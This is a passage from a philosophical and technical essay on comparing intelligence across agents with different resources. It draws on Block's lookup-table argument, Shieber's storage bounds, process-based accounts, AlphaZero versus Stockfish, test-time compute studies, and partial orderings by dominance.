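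The formula also includes what evolution left in people but not how much trial and error that took, so Yudkowsky's estimate of 10^44 evolutionary experiments would not affect a person's score. The same is true of AI models if we start counting after their initial training. P can never exceed 1, however many trillions of words a model has read, whereas E has no upper limit. The slow learner's wasted showings raised its experience to 2.4, but they would not count if we treated that training as part of its starting state.

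### Whether skill deserves the name

A patient who needs an operation should prefer a surgeon who has performed 1,000 successful operations to a gifted beginner. Yet under Chollet's definition, the surgeon's existing skill does not seem to count towards her intelligence. Someone who has finished learning a task has nothing left to generalise, so if a comparison started today, she would score near zero for surgery. Pavese, who argues that skilled behaviour is intelligent because it is skilled, would find this absurd.

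Chollet can accept most of the objection. He says that performance is the right thing to measure when it is what we want, as in surgery. He also denies that his definition of intelligence is the only correct one, and offers it as a guide for research on machines that must handle tasks nobody prepared them for. The dispute is therefore partly about which of two useful qualities to call intelligence.

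The objection is harder to answer when one skill helps an agent learn another. A student who has spent years on mathematics may learn physics quickly. If we test her only on physics, her mathematics counts as priors and lowers her score, although she acquired it by learning. Learning mathematics would also count toward her score if the comparison covered both subjects and started before she had learned either. But Chollet's formal version resets the learner to its starting state before each new task. He says it could be extended to agents that learn throughout their lives, and any comparison between people would need that extension.

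## The same result by different processes

Chollet gives a machine no credit for skill that its makers put into it, so he doesn't judge its intelligence by results alone but also asks how it acquired its skill. Other writers look at what an agent does while it uses its skill, and hold that two agents could give the same answer to every question and still differ in intelligence if only one of them works the answers out.

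In the directory search, suppose agent D is the newcomer who was given an index of every surname's position. D needs one look at the directory, while A, which halves the list, needs up to 20. The index can be small, since a position among 1,000,000 takes 20 bits to write down and all the positions fit into 2.5 megabytes. Someone who sees only the entries the agents return can't tell D from A, and someone who counts looks will rank D higher, even though only A works out where a name is.

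### Block's argument

Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, used a machine of this kind in a general argument against a view of intelligence based on the Turing Test. In that test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Block first strengthened the view. He removed the judge, because judges are easy to fool. When the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a 200-line program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words, his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block also allowed for intelligent beings who are paralysed or who pretend to be stupid. In the improved view, intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies to any series of remarks.

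He then described a machine that has this capacity. Two parties can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. A large team of programmers lists every one in which one party's contributions are sensible, perhaps by writing what Block's fictional Aunt Bertha would say. When a person types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the person answers, the machine does the same with the conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on.

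The argument has three premises:

1. If intelligence is only the capacity to give sensible replies, anything with that capacity is intelligent.
2. A machine that stores every sensible conversation is possible, and it would have that capacity.
3. The machine would not be intelligent, because it only looks up sentences.

Intelligence therefore depends partly on how an agent produces sensible replies, not only on its capacity to produce them. Block calls this conclusion psychologism.

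The third premise is the disputed one. Block supports it with the case of Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and repeats each one's moves against the other. His play is brilliant, but it is no evidence that he is intelligent. To the objection that every computer program borrows its intelligence from its programmers, Block replies that a machine equipped to learn and solve problems would have intelligence of its own, whereas a programmer thought of any clever pun the list machine makes. Block also thinks the machine would be just as unintelligent if the same list had come into being by a cosmic accident, because what it does with the list is so elementary.

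Legg and Hutter reject this premise, since they don't care how an agent gets its results. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that its use of language, rather than its inner process, shows this. A questioner can easily find one gap in the machine's conversation by asking about this week's news, because a list of replies finished last year contains nothing about it. Block answers that someone who had spent 25 years on a desert island wouldn't know the news either, but could still be intelligent.

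Even if all three premises are true, they aren't enough to rank agents. Block uses "intelligent" to mean having thought or reason at all, not having more of it than someone else. His argument could therefore disqualify D, but we couldn't use it to decide whether A is more intelligent than B, which reads from the top at 100,000 times A's speed.

### How long a table could last

Block considers the objection that his machine would be impossibly large. He arbitrarily assumes 10^15 meaningful sentences to choose from at each turn and 100 sentences in an hour's conversation, which makes 10^1,500 possible conversations. The machine could use a shorter list, because it needs only one reply to each series of remarks. But the number of stored replies still grows by a factor of 10^15 with each remark from the judge, so six remarks require 10^90 replies, more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable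 universe.

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, turns this objection into a way to learn about an agent's process from its behaviour. He agrees that Block's machine is conceivable, so passing a test doesn't logically guarantee intelligence. He then asks how long the machine could keep up a conversation if it had to fit inside the universe.

English text carries about one bit of information per character, so each extra character doubles the number of likely conversations. A store of S bits can't hold more than S of them, so it runs out when conversations reach a length of

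L = log₂ S characters

Shieber generously supposes that the universe can store a bit in every cube with sides of 10^−35 metres, which is about the smallest scale at which physics allows storage. He rounds the total up to 10^200 bits. L is then about 670 characters, or 140 words, which take less than a minute to say. Doubling the storage adds only one character to L. Even if the universe could hold 10^1,200 bits, L would be about 4,000 characters, or four minutes of speech.

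Shieber (2014) shortened the limit further in calculations for a later paper, *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*. The original method gives 37 seconds. Signals also need time to cross the store, which reduces the limit to 27 seconds, and a stricter physical bound on storage reduces it to 18. For a machine with a radius of one mile that stores a trillion bits in each cubic centimetre, the limit is 5.6 seconds.

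A judge can expose the machine without trying every conversation. Storing replies to the questions the judge will ask would take little memory, but the machine's makers can't know those questions in advance. Suppose an agent can handle no more than half of all possible conversations. By Shieber's formula, the chance that it will succeed in at least three-quarters of k conversations chosen at random is less than e^(−k/16), or about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations. A look-up table would do far worse. A five-minute conversation contains about 5,000 characters, so there are about 10^1,505 possible conversations, and a table with 10^200 entries would cover fewer than one in 10^1,300 of them. An agent that can talk sensibly for five minutes about whatever the judge brings up is almost certainly not just looking up its replies.

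This inference depends on how the judge conducts the test. A judge learns very little by keeping to topics that the makers prepared for, and people who later read the conversation can't tell that this happened. The judge also has to rule out outside help. Shieber describes a six-line program that takes two Turing Tests at once by passing each judge's messages to the other. Like Jones, it would do very well without any skill of its own.

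Shieber's calculation excludes a machine that stores every conversation it might need, but not every shallow process. People ask some questions far more often than others, and Block suggests that a modest store of conversations combined with tricks like Weizenbaum's might do as well as most people would. Shieber concludes only that Block's argument against the test fails, not that passing the test is enough for intelligence.

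### What a limit reveals

Shieber's result shows more generally that we can infer more about an agent's process from an outcome when we know what resources the agent had. D's index takes up so little memory that finding a name in one look is no sign of thought. If D could store only 1,000 positions, it would find one name in 1,000 at the first look and would need some method for the others. An agent that has no index and still finds every name within 20 looks must be using the order of the list. We can conclude this without examining the agent's inner workings, much as Ryle judged a soldier's procedure by changing the wind and the target. The memory limit has to be too small for the full index, though, so restricting D to ten megabytes would tell us nothing.

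Block answers that physical limits don't matter here, because he is discussing what intelligence is, not which machines anyone could build. If a definition of life implied that paper clips were alive, we could reject it without having a better one. He thinks we can likewise reject a definition of intelligence that applies to his machine, even if the machine could never exist. A defender of such a definition might add that an intelligent agent must avoid methods that need exponentially more resources as the task gets longer. Block replies that this concedes his point, since it is a condition on what happens inside the agent. The condition might also exclude people, because their brains may only delay such growth for long enough to be useful.

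Block is right that how much an agent stores is a fact about its inside, but it is a fact about the agent's resources, not its methods. We can rank agents by what they achieve with a fixed amount of memory, and so exclude his machine, without saying what good thinking consists of. Block says his machine lacks the necessary "richness" of information processing, but admits that he can't explain much more about what this is. He also suggested that a robot might not be thinking even if it worked out its behaviour from a complete theory of someone's psychology, though Shieber reports that Block later decided this went too far. Shieber's result is more useful for judging agents that actually exist, but Block's argument still counts against anyone who says that intelligence is nothing more than sensible behaviour.

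### Performance and competence

A limit can also hide a good process. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when it uses that knowledge. A native English speaker who knows the grammar may still say "swimmed" or get lost in a sentence with several nested clauses, because attention and memory are limited. An English speaker who can't follow Mandarin, by contrast, lacks the relevant knowledge.

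Firestone shows how researchers can tell the two kinds of failure apart. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they may do so because they can't control their hands well. Psychologists removed that constraint by showing babies puppet shows in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated. The babies stared longer at the floating objects, which suggests that they expected unsupported objects to fall.

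Removing a constraint can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees that grow up around people don't learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract. To test this, researchers raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky among people and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. His results are better evidence that chimpanzees can't learn language than their failure to speak is.

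Firestone recommends matching constraints in the same way when we compare people with machines. Researchers can give the machine human limits, give people the machine's limits, or adapt the task to each. For example, people see sharply and in full colour only at the centre of their gaze, while a program may receive an image that is equally sharp everywhere, so showing both the same photograph doesn't give them the same information. Programs that classify images also often have to choose from a fixed list of labels. One labelled a honeycomb-patterned umbrella a chainlink fence, but we can't judge how bizarre that answer is until we see what people would choose from the same list.

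Matching two agents' constraints can show that they have similar abilities despite different results, but we still have to decide which of their differences are only differences in resources. Firestone considers limited working memory a superficial obstacle to understanding long sentences, but the Wechsler scales count working memory towards a person's intelligence. Competence also differs slightly from skill, because it includes knowledge, which may belong to an agent's endowment.

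### Judging by behaviour alone

In *Intelligent Behaviour*, the philosopher Coelho Mollo (2022) argues that an account of intelligence useful to several sciences should not favour any species, origin or inner mechanism. It should also give the concept a role that "cognition" and "rationality" don't already fill, and stay reasonably close to how scientists use the word. He therefore describes intelligence purely in terms of behaviour. On his account, an intelligent system is one whose behaviour is, often enough, general, flexible, goal-directed and adaptive.

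Pavese's account of skilled behaviour includes the last three conditions. Coelho Mollo adds generality, which means behaving appropriately in many different circumstances, and uses it to exclude programs that do only one thing well. He says that Deep Blue and AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, may choose their moves rationally without being intelligent. The directory searchers also lack generality, whichever method they use.

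He replies to Block that his account lists signs by which scientists can recognise intelligence, rather than defining it. Such a list may fail in contrived cases and still be useful for real animals and machines. Mechanisms become relevant later, when researchers want to explain how a system behaves intelligently. He suggests, for instance, that something like an inner map may be enough for navigation, while the most flexible behaviour may require inner representations that combine as words do.

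This reply protects the account from Block's argument, because Coelho Mollo doesn't claim that intelligence is only a capacity for behaviour. But generality and flexibility come in degrees, and an agent might have more of them just because it has more memory to store responses. The account leaves open whether that would make the agent more intelligent, which makes it harder to use for comparing agents.

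### Attempting, failing and revising

Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*. They argue that intelligence consists in the activity of attempting, failing and revising, and that a finished proof or painting is only a trace of it. They identify seven features of this activity: making and revising attempts, returning to the work over time, tolerating uncertainty, responding to the material, deciding which problems are worth solving, answering to other people, and changing as a result of practice.

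They call two systems weakly equivalent if their outputs match and strongly equivalent if they share the seven features. Strongly equivalent systems may use different algorithms, so a brain and a computer could qualify. Their example of weak equivalence is Centaur, a language model trained on more than ten million choices people made in 160 psychology experiments. It predicts people's choices better than models designed for the particular tasks. But its predictions often still fit people's choices when researchers remove the instructions or make them misleading, which suggests it isn't following the instructions as a person would.

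An experiment cited by Richardson and colleagues shows why the difference matters for people. Secondary-school students with unrestricted access to an AI system solved more mathematics practice problems, but when they lost access, they scored 17% lower than students who had never had it. Their better results had come from the system's work, and they had missed practice that would have improved their own work.

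Richardson and colleagues warn that a language model's written reasoning is often an unreliable record of how the model reached its answer. The reasoning is more informative when the task is too hard for the model to solve without writing out the steps, although the model may still leave out some of what influenced its answer. The limit on what the model can do without writing makes more of its process visible, as a limit on storage does in Shieber's argument.

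To measure process, Richardson and colleagues propose giving people and machines the same four tests, which they call process audits:

- The examiner poses a problem that lacks the information needed for a single answer, and checks whether the solver notices.
- The examiner adds new information partway through, and checks whether the solver changes its approach.
- The examiner disputes the solver's answer, and checks whether the solver deals with the objection or simply gives in.
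- The examiner brings the solver back to the same or a related problem later, and checks whether it still benefits from the first session after losing its stored record of it.

These tests examine only behaviour, although they include behaviour during a task as well as the final answer. Block's imaginary machine could pass the first three by looking up suitable responses. It might fail the fourth, because it keeps nothing from a conversation except the transcript. The fourth test is harder to apply equally to people and programs, because an examiner can delete a program's files but not a person's memories. Richardson and colleagues would instead have people return after weeks or months.

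The audits may also undervalue expertise. Suppose one person solves a puzzle at the first attempt, while another tries and revises five wrong approaches before reaching the same answer. The second person shows more attempting and revising, but most people would think the first was better at the puzzle. Richardson and colleagues could reply that the first person's failures happened during earlier practice. But an audit of a single task would miss those failures, and some good methods never involve any, as when Agent A halves the list correctly every time and has nothing to revise.

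### Human standards and wasted effort

Judging agents by process may favour human ways of thinking. Block avoids this by ruling out only one kind of process. He imagines Martians who behave as we do but whose minds work quite differently, and says denying their intelligence would be "crude human chauvinism". Richardson and colleagues also deny that all intelligence is human-like. They find the same cycle of trial and revision in honeybee swarms, whose scouts explore possible nest sites, advertise them by dancing and signal other scouts to stop advertising rival sites.

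But a list of required features is riskier than Block's single exclusion. Most of the seven come from studies of how scientists, artists and other skilled people work. Requiring an agent to answer to others, for example, would count against a solitary animal that solved problems well on its own. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns of another risk, "anthropofabulation", which means scoring other minds against an exaggerated idea of what humans can do. People, too, often overlook missing information and give in to weak objections, so a machine's score on an audit means little until people have taken the same audit.

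Even careful researchers can assume that a task requires the mechanism people use for it. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) describe how human bias can distort the interpretation of results. Earlier work had suggested that certain visual reasoning tasks require feedback mechanisms, but Funke and colleagues found that these mechanisms might not be necessary.

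The other objection is that a process seems to deserve no credit if it never leads to good results. Richardson and colleagues accept that a solver with a worse answer but a fuller process could score higher on their features. This is reasonable for a single answer, since a good method can fail through bad luck, as it did for the player who said yes in the thirteenth round. It is much less reasonable if the fuller process does worse on every kind of problem, however long it continues. Revising one's work is valuable because it usually improves the work, or at least the person doing it. The students who lost access to the AI system would have gained from struggling with the practice problems, and that gain would have appeared in their later results.

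The table compares one agent with another in each of the four possible cases:

| Result and process | Example | Judged by result | Judged by process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better result, better process | A with B's speed, compared with B | More intelligent | More intelligent |
| Better result, worse process | D with its index, compared with A | More intelligent | Less intelligent |
| Worse result, better process | A, compared with B at its usual speed | Less intelligent | More intelligent |
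| Worse result, worse process | B with A's speed, compared with A | Less intelligent | Less intelligent |

The two views disagree only in the middle rows, where one agent has an advantage in resources. D has an index that A lacks, and B is far faster than A, like chess programs that win mainly by searching more positions than their opponents can. If we took away the index and made the speeds equal, A would find names sooner than B or D. Agents with equal resources could still end up in the middle rows through luck, or because a generally good method suited one task badly. But this should happen less often as we test them on more tasks, because we would have little reason to call a process better if it kept giving worse results with equal resources.

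## Whether more resources can make up for less skill

If an agent could always make up for a poor method by getting more resources, skill would be just one way to save resources, and there would be little reason to rank agents by skill separately. Whether more resources can make up for a poor method depends on how fast the amount it needs grows as the task gets larger.

Imagine a lock with 30 switches, each of which can be up or down. Only one of the 1.07 billion combinations opens it. A machine that tries a million combinations a second needs at most 18 minutes. Each extra switch doubles the number of combinations, so a machine a thousand times as fast can handle only ten more switches in about the same time. Suppose that each switch clicks faintly when it is in the right position. A locksmith who listens for the clicks and sets one switch a second opens a 40-switch lock in 40 seconds. With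 100 switches she needs 100 seconds, while the faster machine could need about 40 trillion years.

Speed is worth far more when costs grow slowly. The table starts from a machine that can just finish a task of size 100 in the time available, then makes the machine a thousand times as fast:

| How the cost grows | Example | Largest task it can now finish |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles with each added step | Trying every setting of a lock | 110 |
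| With the square of the size | Comparing every pair in a group | 3,162 |
| In proportion to the size | Reading a list | 100,000 |
| By one step when the size doubles | Halving a sorted list | 10^2000 |

Agent B (third row) reads the directory from the top. Its speed makes up for its method in directories of up to about 2.1 million names, and beyond that agent A is faster. The last row shows that extra speed can help most when an agent already has the best method.

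For any given lock, a fast enough machine could match the locksmith, but no single machine could match her on every lock. Her method would be useless if the switches didn't click, just as searching a directory by repeatedly halving it is useless when the names are out of order.

### When a good enough answer will do

Many practical problems look like the lock. The writer Ramez Naam used this to argue that AI systems could not improve themselves very quickly, because each gain in intelligence would require more computation than the last. The essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* replies that such limits constrain agents less than they seem to.

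One reason is that a nearly perfect answer is often enough. In the travelling salesman problem, the task is to find the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start. A machine that checked a billion routes a second would need almost two years for 20 cities, and a machine a thousand times faster could handle only 22 in the same time. But by 2007, researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. They had also found the exact shortest route for a problem with 85,900 cities, because typical problems are easier than the worst case that the theory describes.

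People can also change the problem so that it takes less skill. A warehouse robot may be worse than a human worker at finding its way around, but its owners can mark the floor with lines or barcodes so that it can always detect its position.

These replies counter Naam's argument, but they give less support to the idea that resources can replace skill. A shortcut for finding good routes is a better method that somebody had to devise. The painted floor works because people did some of the robot's navigation in advance. Only two of the essay's replies, faster hardware and more hardware, rely on resources alone, and the lock example shows that these can add little.

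The essay also argues that a small gain can have a large effect, which does help the case for resources. The chess champion Magnus Carlsen's highest rating was 2882, and the program Komodo was rated about 3358 in 2016. Under the standard formula, Komodo would score an average of 94% of the points against Carlsen. If no games were drawn, it would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. An agent that uses a thousand times the resources to play slightly better may therefore win almost every time.

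### Deep Blue and AlphaZero

Chess provides the best measurements of how far resources can make up for skill. A player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so a program that examines every line of play must become about a thousand times as fast to look two moves further ahead, one by each side. With alpha-beta search, which skips lines that cannot affect the choice, the same speedup can add about four moves. Alpha-beta search works best when the program considers good moves first, so a program with more knowledge of chess can look further ahead at the same speed.

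In May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½ over six games. Deep Blue could examine about 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in three minutes. Even if Kasparov considered 1,000 positions in that time (100 branches of ten positions each), which is more than experts usually do, Deep Blue could examine more than ten million times as many, yet it won by only one point. It also had more than speed, because people had programmed it with a good deal of knowledge about which positions are strong.

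Twenty years later, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) described AlphaZero, a program that started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. AlphaZero played 100 games at one minute a move against Stockfish, a leading program of Deep Blue's type. It examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, and won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. In shogi, or Japanese chess, it searched 40,000 positions a second against 35 million for a program called Elmo, and won 90 games, drew 2 and lost 8.

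Stockfish had only a gigabyte of memory for storing positions, and it was given a fixed minute per move, so it couldn't save time for difficult ones. The final version of the paper, published in *Science* in 2018, reported a fairer match of 1,000 games under tournament time limits. AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6. AlphaZero also beat Stockfish with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, in which it searched about a ten-thousandth as many positions.

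AlphaZero had a better method than Stockfish for choosing which positions to examine and examined fewer of them, but it probably did more arithmetic in the same minute. It ran each position through a large neural network on a machine with four TPUs, Google's processors for such networks. The first generation of TPUs could perform up to 92 trillion simple operations a second. If AlphaZero's four were of this kind and fully used, it performed about 4.6 billion operations per position. Stockfish ran 64 threads, and at a typical 3 billion processor cycles a second for each, it used fewer than 3,000 cycles per position.

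Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero's rating rose faster than Stockfish's as they gave both programs more time per move.

### Skill as stored computation

AlphaZero's judgement came from an enormous amount of earlier computation. For each position, its network gives a probability p for every move and a prediction v of the final result. During training, the program ran 800 simulated continuations before each move and turned them into a second, usually better, set of move probabilities, π. When the game ended, the result z was 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusted the network's weights, θ, to reduce

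l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is large when the network predicted the wrong result. The second is large when its move probabilities differ from those the simulations produced, and the third keeps the weights small. The network thus learns to predict immediately what the program previously needed 800 simulations to compute. The next simulations start from these better predictions, and the process repeats.

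AlphaZero learned chess by playing 44 million games against itself in nine hours, using 5,000 TPUs to play the games and another 64 to adjust the network. The four-TPU machine it used in its match against Stockfish would have needed about 15 months to play the same games. At the speeds Silver and colleagues report, AlphaZero examined about 3.2 trillion positions during self-play. This was more than 100 times the number it examined in all 100 match games, assuming each game lasted 60 moves on each side.

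Whether AlphaZero won by skill or by resources therefore depends on when we start counting. If we start at the beginning of the match, its network was part of its method, and it played better than Stockfish while examining far fewer positions. If we start at the beginning of its nine hours of training, when it moved at random, we must also count the 45,000 TPU-hours that produced the network as resources. But if we measure resources by positions examined, AlphaZero used fewer even when we include training. Stockfish examined about 25 trillion positions during the match alone, nearly eight times as many as AlphaZero did in training and the match together.

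Programs can store the results of computation in ways that involve much less skill. Many chess programs use endgame tables, calculated in advance by working backwards from every possible finish. The tables give the best move in any position with up to six pieces, and sometimes seven, but are useless when there are more on the board. Chess has more than 10^40 possible positions, so AlphaZero met almost none of them in training. Its network can't be a table of this kind, because it had to extend what it learned to positions it had never seen.

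What AlphaZero learned was still specific to one game. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. Silver and colleagues used the same learning method to train a separate network for each of chess, shogi and Go. So if we count from before training and treat each network as stored computation, the learning method is still a skill, one that works in several games. AlphaZero's designers wrote this method, so it did not come from AlphaZero's own computation.

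Storing computation is worthwhile when an agent will use the result often. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (Emadi, 2026), a review of how AI developers can divide their budgets, compares two imaginary systems that answer questions equally well. One costs 5,000 units to build and 0.04 per answer. The other costs 1,600 to build and 0.09 per answer, because it looks things up. The first is cheaper only if it answers more than (5,000 − 1,600) ÷ (0.09 − 0.04), or 68,000, questions. Copying a skilled program also spreads the cost of developing it over many machines. As *Complexity no Bar to AI* notes, training a champion human Go player takes at least 15 years, while another computer needs only a copy of AlphaZero.

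### Speed, number and quality

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three ways a mind could far exceed ours. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. At 10,000 times our speed, it could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds working together. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human and also thinks much better. Bostrom argues that any of the three could eventually build the other two, so all three could achieve the same things in the long run. He thinks they may still differ in what they can do directly.

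Large numbers of agents help most when a task can be split into parts. Bostrom doubts that an office building full of hack writers could produce a novel as good as Proust's. In 1999, Kasparov won a chess game against more than 50,000 people, who voted on their moves, had a day for each one and were advised by several strong young players.

Many minds can also attempt the whole task separately, but then someone must recognise the best attempt. Emadi gives an example in which each attempt uses 1 unit of a 12-unit budget and has a 20% chance of being right. The weaker of two judges uses another 0.1 units per attempt and picks a right answer 65% of the time when there is one. The budget then covers ten attempts, and at least one is right 89% of the time, but the system returns a right answer only 58% of the time. The better judge uses 0.8 units per attempt and picks a right answer 95% of the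 time when there is one. The budget then covers only six attempts, but the system returns a right answer 70% of the time. With the weaker judge, it could never exceed 65%, however many attempts it made.

It is harder to say whether more speed can make up for less skill. In 1993, the writer Vernor Vinge imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight.

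One reason to say no is that speeding up the dog gives it more thoughts but no new kinds of thought. If it can't represent a proof or a plan for next year, thinking for longer won't help it do so. Its memory also stays the same size, and some tasks need a minimum amount of memory however long an agent spends on them.

The dog would also see no more of the world in a day than it does now, and thought can't always replace evidence. Emadi proves this with a simple example. Two quantities, X and Y, have a correlation of 0.8, and each has an average of 0 and the same spread. Either X causes Y or Y causes X, and the observations look identical in both cases. If someone sets X to 1, the average of Y becomes 0.8 if X causes Y, and stays at 0 if Y causes X. An agent that has only the observations can do no better than guess 0.4, halfway between, and will be wrong by 0.4 in either case. More thinking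 cannot reduce this error, but an experiment could. A brilliant mind faces the same limit, though it is more likely to think of the experiment.

The case for the dog relies on general-purpose computers being able to imitate one another, given enough time and memory. If a dog's brain were such a computer, it could work through a human's thoughts one small step at a time, and it could do so quickly if it ran fast enough. *Complexity no Bar to AI* considers an ant that might come to understand human civilisation in this way, given billions of years and galaxies of notebooks. The essay objects that the understanding would be in the notebooks, not the ant, and asks how the ant came to be able to use them.

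The case of the dog also depends on that question. To imitate another mind, an agent has to follow arbitrary instructions accurately and record its progress. People can do this with pencil and paper, but dogs can't, and running a dog's brain faster wouldn't give it the ability. The argument from computing therefore supports the claim that a fast enough person could match a superhuman mind much better than it supports the claim that a fast dog could match a person.

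Even a person might not gain skill by carrying out a more skilled agent's computations. Someone who worked through AlphaZero's assessment of a single chess position by hand, at one operation a second, could need 146 years. At the end they would have a good estimate of who was winning, but they might understand chess no better than before, because the skill would be in the instructions they followed.

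Vinge allowed that a cleverly rewired dog might be different, and so might one with a bigger brain. *Complexity no Bar to AI* reports that a human has about 86 billion neurons and a cat 760 million, a ratio of 113 to 1. If people think better than cats largely because they have more neurons of much the same kind, then what Bostrom calls quality comes partly from a resource other than speed. Neuron count can't be the whole explanation, since elephants have about three times as many neurons as people. The essay attributes much of the difference to running an elephant's body.

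### Exchange rates for language models

Developers of language models can train a larger model or let a smaller one think for longer about each question. In a 2025 conference paper, Snell and colleagues compared the two approaches on 500 mathematics problems. The small model could either search through possible solutions, using a second model to judge them, or revise its own answers. With the same total computation, it could outperform a model 14 times its size on problems it sometimes solved without the extra thinking. The larger model did better on the hardest problems, and when the model was expected to answer very many questions.

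Snell and colleagues also found that choosing the approach to suit each problem's difficulty took as little as a quarter of the computation needed to generate many answers and keep the best. In a September 2026 review, Emadi questions which computation this comparison counted. To estimate a problem's difficulty, the researchers had the model answer it 2,048 times, but they left those answers out of the comparison. Their largest search used 256 answers. If the better approach needs only 64 answers where the simple one needs 256, it uses 192 fewer, but generating 2,048 answers to choose the approach would add more than ten times that number. Estimating difficulty with less computation might preserve the advantage, but the researchers didn't test how little would be enough.

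Emadi also has reservations about the comparison because it leaves out the compute used to train the judging and revising models. Another reservation is that its headline version used the answer key to sort problems by difficulty, which nobody could do with real users' questions, though the paper also reported a version that sorted the problems without the key. Extra thinking needed some skill to be useful, since about 38% of correct answers became wrong when the model simply kept revising.

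Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimated that better algorithms reduce the computation needed to train a model by a factor of about six each year. At that rate, a model that took 216 units to train would take 36 a year later and 1 after three years.

However, the rate at which resources make up for skill changes with scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones, so the measured gain depends on the scale of the comparison. In one hypothetical example, a design cuts the operations needed by a factor of 1.1 when training uses 10^20 operations and by a factor of 4 when it uses 10^25. In another, a developer's 2026 methods use 3 × 10^25 operations to produce a model that its 2025 methods could have matched with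 10^26, a gain of about 3.3. If the developer compares the same methods at the smaller scale it used in 2025, the gain is only 2.5.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from methods. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of publicly known model designs and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better text improved efficiency by a factor of 12.0 and better designs by 3.7. If the two factors multiply, the total is about 44 in six years, or less than twofold a year. This is far below the estimate by Ho and colleagues, but Patel and Han used no more than 10^19 operations, covered only the first stage of training and scored the models on fairly easy tests. In their experiment, most of what looks like better methods is better data, which is a resource for the model, although people needed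 skill to collect and filter it.

The largest developers have more direct evidence. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports how well each of Anthropic's models predicted text after the first stage of training. According to a Chinese news report on the essay, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the most capable available, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

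In the report's figures for OpenAI's models, GPT-4o and o1 also predicted text almost equally well, but o1 had much more training in reasoning. On an index of general ability, GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than either and scored 137. Training in reasoning therefore raised the score more than better text prediction did. The difference between o1 and GPT-4o was not due to method alone, because training in reasoning also takes computation, and o1 used more computation to answer each question.

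Kaplan still calls computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it to run experiments and produce training data. Researchers discover better methods by trying out ideas, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a shortage of either ideas or computers limits how useful the other can be. Part of the improvement that a new model gets from better methods therefore comes from computation its developer used for earlier experiments, and most of that computation isn't counted in the figure for training the model.

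## Ranking agents that have different resources

When two agents have different resources, researchers can test each with what it has, give both the same budget, swap their resources, or test each at many budgets and plot its scores as a performance curve. These methods measure different things and can rank the same two agents in opposite orders.

Testing each agent with its own endowment shows which will do better in practice. Someone looking for a name in the directory of 1,000,000 entries should ask B, the fast reader, which needs at most 10 units of time, while A, which repeatedly halves the list, may need 20. But we can't tell from this result whether B does better because of its method or its speed, or whether it would still do better with a larger directory.

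Giving agents an equal budget of one resource leaves the differences in their other resources, so which agent wins can depend on the resource chosen. If each agent may take 20 looks, A can find any name, while B can find only one name in 50,000. If each has 10 units of time, B can find any name, while A can find about one in 1,000.

### Dominance and crossing curves

One agent dominates another if it does at least as well at every budget and better at some. This table gives the chance that each searcher has found a randomly chosen name within a given time. C reads from a tape at a tenth of B's speed.

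| Time allowed, in units | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 10% | 1% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 100% | 10% |
| 17 | 13% | 100% | 17% |
| 18 | 26% | 100% | 18% |
| 20 | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When time is limited, B dominates both A and C. Neither A nor C dominates the other, because their curves cross between 17 and 18 units of time. C is better when time is short, even though A's longest search takes only a fifth as long as C's. If we limit looks instead of time, A dominates both B and C, which tie with each other. Anyone who claims that one agent dominates another therefore has to say which resource is limited.

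Dominance is useful because an agent that is never behind stays level or ahead however we weight the budgets. But it leaves many pairs of agents unranked. Yudkowsky suggested that we might have to settle for such a partial ordering. Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that comparison is more fundamental than measurement. We may be able to order some agents without a unit that measures all of them. Wang expects only a partial order even among versions of his own AI system, NARS, because which version is better may depend on the task and the environment.

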